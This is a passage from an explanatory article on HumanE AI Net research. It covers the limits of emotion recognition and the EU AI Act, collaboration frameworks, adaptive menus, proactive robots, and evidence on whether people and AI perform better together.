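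One defence of the plan is that it never relied on faces alone. Voice, posture and context can rule out some explanations of a scowl. A system also doesn't have to choose a single emotion. *Emotion as a Distribution* (2026), which cites the review, instead estimates probabilities for valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how intense or activated it is).

Even a model that outputs probabilities depends on who supplies its labels. If observers supply them, the model learns to predict what observers think, which may differ from what the person feels. Tsfasman found a related problem when comparing observers' ratings of group emotion in the meeting recordings with what participants remembered. The ratings matched memory no better than chance, which was estimated by shuffling them in time 10,000 times. The observers may have misjudged the emotions, or the group's emotions may have had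 little to do with what its members remembered. The study can't separate these explanations, but it shows that observers' ratings are a poor substitute for asking people what they remember.

A stronger test of emotion recognition would collect people's own reports of their feelings soon after unscripted events, in several cultures. Self-reports are imperfect, but they are more direct evidence of feelings than a stranger's guess. One model would be given only the context, and a second would also be given faces, voices and heart rates. If the second predicted new people's reports clearly better, these signals would carry usable information. If it didn't, the apparent success of emotion recognition would come mostly from knowing the situation.

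Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, however accurate they are, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings, the Act generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk, which adds obligations but doesn't ban it. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, and excludes physical states such as pain or tiredness. AI developed and used solely for scientific research is exempt from the Act.

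Researchers can therefore keep studying emotions in meetings, but a company generally can't sell employers a tool that infers workers' emotions from their faces. An assistant that predicts only what people will remember is probably outside the ban, since memory isn't an emotion. But the microproject also planned to study how emotions affect memory, and an assistant that inferred employees' emotions for that purpose would probably be illegal in an EU workplace.

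## People and AI systems working together

Lukowicz called the AI the network wanted a "cognitive exoskeleton", which should improve people's results and leave them in charge. This standard is easier to meet than human-AI synergy, in which a person and an AI system together outperform the better of the two alone. Suppose a doctor gets 70 per cent of diagnoses right, an AI system gets 85 per cent, and the doctor using the system gets 80 per cent. The system has improved the doctor's results, but this is not synergy because the AI alone would have made fewer mistakes.

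The 2019 research plan aimed to meet both standards. Crowley and Lukowicz distinguish interaction, collaboration and symbiosis. Interaction concerns the channels between people and machines, such as conversation and augmented reality. Collaboration adds cooperation, which requires a system to have some awareness of its partner's attention and emotions. In symbiosis, people and AI combine their skills and experience to achieve more together than they could separately, which is very close to synergy.

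### Five levels of collaboration

*A Hierarchical Framework for Collaborative Artificial Intelligence* (Crowley, Coutaz and colleagues, 2023) divides collaboration into five levels according to what the partners must share. Its running example is a hypothetical service robot that might, for instance, cook dinner with its owner. The framework came from a working group of AI4EU, an EU project that built a shared AI platform. According to AI4Europe's *A Hierarchical Framework for Collaborative Intelligent Systems*, HumanE AI Net then adopted and expanded it.

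At the reactive level, the partners share signals from their senses and movements, and each responds at once to the other. If the owner turns round with a hot pan when the robot is 1.5 metres away, and the gap is shrinking by 1 metre per second, the robot has 1.5 seconds to get out of the way. Human reflexes take 80 to 300 milliseconds, and the robot should react about as fast. Robots can learn such reflexes by reinforcement learning, but they may need an enormous number of trials, usually in a simulator.

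At the situational level, the partners share a situation model and a vocabulary for it. If the owner says the sauce is sticking, the robot has to identify the pan that holds the sauce and interpret "sticking". Crowley and colleagues point out that conventional object detectors recognise only the categories in their training data. A robot that relies on them cannot represent an unfamiliar gadget in its model, even if the owner explains what the gadget does.

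The operational level covers intentions, tasks, plans and authority. If the owner asks the robot to make sure the sauce doesn't burn, the robot has to know whether it may turn down the heat itself or should call the owner. People settle such questions in several ways. An aircraft crew has a strict chain of command, other teams give each member authority over certain tasks, and footballers are largely free to take the initiative.

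Praxical collaboration involves sharing know-how gained from training or experience. The word comes from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who used it for what people learn about tools by using them. In the kitchen, this includes how the owner likes the sauce, where the knives go, and when a helpful comment becomes annoying. The owner should be able to explain these once and have the robot remember them. Crowley and colleagues considered learning from explanations an open problem.

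At the creative level, the partners share problems and possible solutions. If there is no cream, the robot might suggest yoghurt. The owner might object that yoghurt curdles, and the robot might then propose stirring it in after the pan has cooled. The paper's historical example is R1, a program with about 500 rules that helped salespeople at Digital Equipment Corporation configure computers in the 1980s. It repaid the initial investment tenfold within its first year of use.

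Crowley and colleagues say that each level builds on the abilities below it, but R1 is a counterexample because it had no reflexes or perception. Today's language models can likewise help invent a recipe but can't carry a pan across a room. The order makes more sense for robots that share a space with people than for AI in general. The framework is still useful for diagnosing failures. For example, a better camera won't help a robot that detects burning sauce but has no information that it is allowed to touch the dial.

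### User models and menus that plan ahead

To work with someone, a system also needs some idea of what that person will do. The 2019 research plan calls for user models that support both forward and inverse modelling. Forward modelling predicts behaviour, such as how long someone will take to find a command. Inverse modelling infers the habits or goals behind a person's behaviour. The survey *Modeling Human Behavior* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022) describes one general method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes what somebody does and estimates the rewards that would explain it. Crowley and Lukowicz wanted user models to draw on psychological theories of cause and effect, so that a system could adapt to a new person without a large record of their behaviour.

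A team at Aalto University, Sorbonne University and the University of Luxembourg used forward models to rearrange software menus. Todi, Bailly and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, name the network among their funders. They treat the menu as a reinforcement learning problem. A state consists of the current menu and an estimate of the user's expertise and interests, which the system infers from clicks. The possible actions are to move or swap items or groups, add or remove a separator, or leave the menu alone. The reward for a change is the predicted saving in time,

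r = Σ wᵢ (Tᵢ,old − Tᵢ,new)

where wᵢ is the share of clicks that go to item i, and Tᵢ,old and Tᵢ,new are the predicted times to select it before and after the change.

The predicted times come from three models of how people search. In the first, users read from top to bottom. In the second, they skip to the group that seems relevant, and in the third, they look where they remember the item being. When the item isn't where the user expects it, all three add a penalty for surprise, followed by a slower search.

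The penalty makes planning ahead important. In a made-up example, moving "Print" to the top makes each of its next three uses 1.2 seconds slower and every later use 0.5 seconds faster. The user is 0.1 seconds behind after ten uses but 4.9 seconds ahead after 20. The system compares such outcomes using Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in AlphaGo. The search simulates many sequences of changes and concentrates on the promising ones.

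The system can also be set to be more or less cautious. Suppose a change to the menu would save 0.4 seconds for someone who reads from the top and 0.3 seconds for someone who searches by group, but add 0.2 seconds for someone who relies on memory. The average is a small gain, so the system would make the change if it were set to go by the average. On a conservative setting, it would go by the worst case and leave the menu alone.

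In simulations, the planner found a change with a predicted benefit 92.7 per cent of the time. But the same user models chose and scored the changes, so a test with people was more informative. Eighteen participants made 6,480 selections from 15-item menus. Some menus stayed fixed, some adapted to how often participants clicked each item, and the planner rearranged the rest. Selections took 2.16 seconds on average with the planner, a statistically significant improvement over both the fixed menus (2.28 seconds) and the frequency-based ones (2.30 seconds). The difference between the planner and the frequency-based menus was larger for items below the top three, which took 2.45 seconds with the planner and 2.80 with the frequency-based menus. Fifteen participants noticed that the frequency-based menus were changing, but only two worked out how they changed.

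A saving of about 5 per cent is modest, and the comparison probably overstates the planner's advantage. The menus started in random order, and one participant complained that the items in the fixed menus were not grouped intuitively. A competent designer would have grouped related items. The study therefore supports planning over simple reordering by frequency, but doesn't show that an adaptive menu beats a well-designed fixed one.

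In the microproject that followed, Sorbonne and Aalto planned to add inverse modelling by inferring each user's search strategy from past interactions. For example, the models might predict that a user takes 3 seconds to find the twelfth item by reading from the top and 1.3 seconds from memory. A user who repeatedly finds it in 1.4 seconds probably remembers where it is, so the system should leave it there. ISIR gives no results for this microproject.

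### Robots that offer help unasked

A robot that helps without being asked must also weigh the benefit of an action against the chance that it is unwelcome. In *Two ways to make your robot proactive*, Buyukgoz, Grosinger and colleagues (2022) compared two ways for a robot to decide when to act. The researchers, from the Sorbonne, Örebro University and SoftBank Robotics Europe, acknowledge the network's grant.

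With the first method, the robot infers what a person intends. The simulated person has four possible goals, each requiring four steps: hiking, walking the dog, watching television or reading. The robot counts the steps left for each goal and assumes the person is pursuing the one with the fewest. At first all four goals tie, so the robot does nothing. Once the person picks up a backpack, the hike needs only three more steps, and the robot fetches the water bottle.

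With the second method, the robot predicts what will happen and asks whether it could improve matters. Each state has a desirability between 0 and 1. The value of acting now is

min(1 − D, B)

where D is the desirability of the present state and B is that of the states the action would lead to. Dirty breakfast dishes reduce D to 0.6, so washing them can score at most 0.4, however clean they get. Other versions of the formula look ahead. Two steps into the future, the person may be outdoors in rain, with a desirability of 0.4, or in hail, with a desirability of 0. A warning therefore becomes much more urgent than the washing-up.

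Each method made an obvious mistake on its own. The robot that considered only intentions helped pack for the hike and then announced that everything was ready, although hail was possible. The robot that considered only predictions warned about the hail but didn't help with packing. A robot that combined the two methods fetched the bottle first, because that scored 0.5 and the dishes scored 0.4, and later warned about the hail.

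The combination worked, but Buyukgoz and colleagues had set the desirability scores by hand and used a fixed adjustment to turn intentions into comparable scores. They acknowledge that the robot would have washed the dishes first if they had scored dirty dishes as a bigger problem. They tested a single scenario with no human participants, and assumed that the person acts rationally and that the robot can observe everything relevant. In a real home, the robot might hand a water bottle to someone who moved a backpack only to vacuum under it.

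The simulation also couldn't test whether people want this much help. Buyukgoz and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Peng and colleagues in which users of a robotic shopping assistant preferred a medium level of initiative to a high or low one. They planned to test their own system next on a Pepper robot in a real home.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Lukowicz describes pancreatic surgery with the network's augmented-reality glasses as "effectively a collaboration between AI and the surgeon". CORDIS doesn't mention any trial that measured whether the glasses improve operations. A trial would need to compare surgeons with and without them, for instance on complications and how completely they remove tumours. The glasses would only have to improve on the unaided surgeon, because the AI can't operate alone. When AI can do the whole task, a person and AI working together also have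 to do better than the AI alone.

A 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The tasks included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as synergy when people were better than the AI at the task and a loss when the AI was better. Explanations of the AI's output, on which HumanE AI Net put so much weight, did not produce synergy.

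A better AI makes synergy harder because it leaves fewer mistakes for a person to correct. If an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right and a person overrules it 20 times, correcting six mistakes but spoiling 14 right answers, the final score is 82. The person improves on the AI's score only if more than half of these interventions are right. Someone who made the same six corrections but spoiled only two right answers would raise the score to 94. People therefore need to know when to disagree with the AI, which they can hardly learn unless they are told which decisions were right.

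Berger and colleagues found that most of the studies gave people little chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session with a median of 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with such feedback. The team re-analysed all 74 using Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (performance together − performance of the better one alone) / standard deviation

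so positive values mean synergy.

| Conditions in the studies | Estimated g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The clearest result is that explanations without feedback were associated with worse joint performance. A plausible reason is that a good explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people need to see outcomes to learn when to believe the explanation. The estimate for explanations with feedback is encouraging, but its interval includes zero and it is based on only 24 of the 370 effect sizes. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it.

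In three studies with data on individual trials, people learned to follow a better AI when they had informative signals about it. This reduces losses, but people who only follow the AI more closely can at best match its performance. For synergy, they also have to recognise when they know better than the AI. Combining independent human and AI judgements statistically has often produced synergy, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in how people use AI advice.

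These results are a good argument for automation. When an AI system is clearly better than people at a task, their corrections can make the results worse, which in medicine could mean more missed diagnoses. The studies in the meta-analysis also predate the current generation of AI models. As AI overtakes people more widely, more tasks will fall into the category where Vaccaro and colleagues found losses.

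One reply is that people want other things besides accuracy. A patient may accept a treatment with a slightly lower chance of success because its side effects are milder, and the patient should make that choice. Doctors who leave every diagnosis to a machine may also lose the ability to notice when it fails. But when the AI is more accurate, preserving people's control and skill means accepting more errors, and advocates of collaboration should say how many they would accept.

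Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that researchers often use the wrong measure to judge systems described as "human in the loop". They reserve that term for systems in which the AI decides and people supply labels or corrections, but in many systems described this way, a person decides and the AI assists. Their example is a doctor who prescribes steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee. The AI points out the risk, and the doctor either changes the prescription or explains that relieving acute pain comes first. They argue that the AI's accuracy is a poor measure of success in such a case, and that researchers should ask whether patients fare better with the system than without it, and whether the doctor needs it at all.

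This standard suits the surgical glasses and the adaptive menus, but it could also be too low, because a doctor might improve with an AI's help and still do worse than the AI alone. A fair trial should therefore also test the AI alone wherever it can do the task.

Natarajan and colleagues would automate well-defined tasks, such as detecting signs of Alzheimer's disease in patient data, but leave the choice of treatment to a doctor. The automated task is often part of a larger one for which a person remains responsible. This seems a better division of labour than having a doctor recheck every scan, provided that somebody measures how often the automated part fails.

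### The conferences and the handbook

The network's work on collaboration has continued mainly through Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence, a conference series it launched with the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre. The first conference took place in 2022, and the organisers scheduled the fourth for June 2025 in Pisa. TU Delft lists Lukowicz among the editors of the 2023 proceedings, *Augmenting Human Intellect*.

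The network's *Handbook of Human-AI Collaboration*, an open-access book by Mohamed Chetouani, Lukowicz and the psychologist Andrzej Nowak, may not be out yet. The German bookseller Schweitzer Online lists it without a publication date and marks Lukowicz's biography as "under preparation". Six of the book's eight section titles mention foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, whereas the 2019 research plan emphasised hybrid representations.
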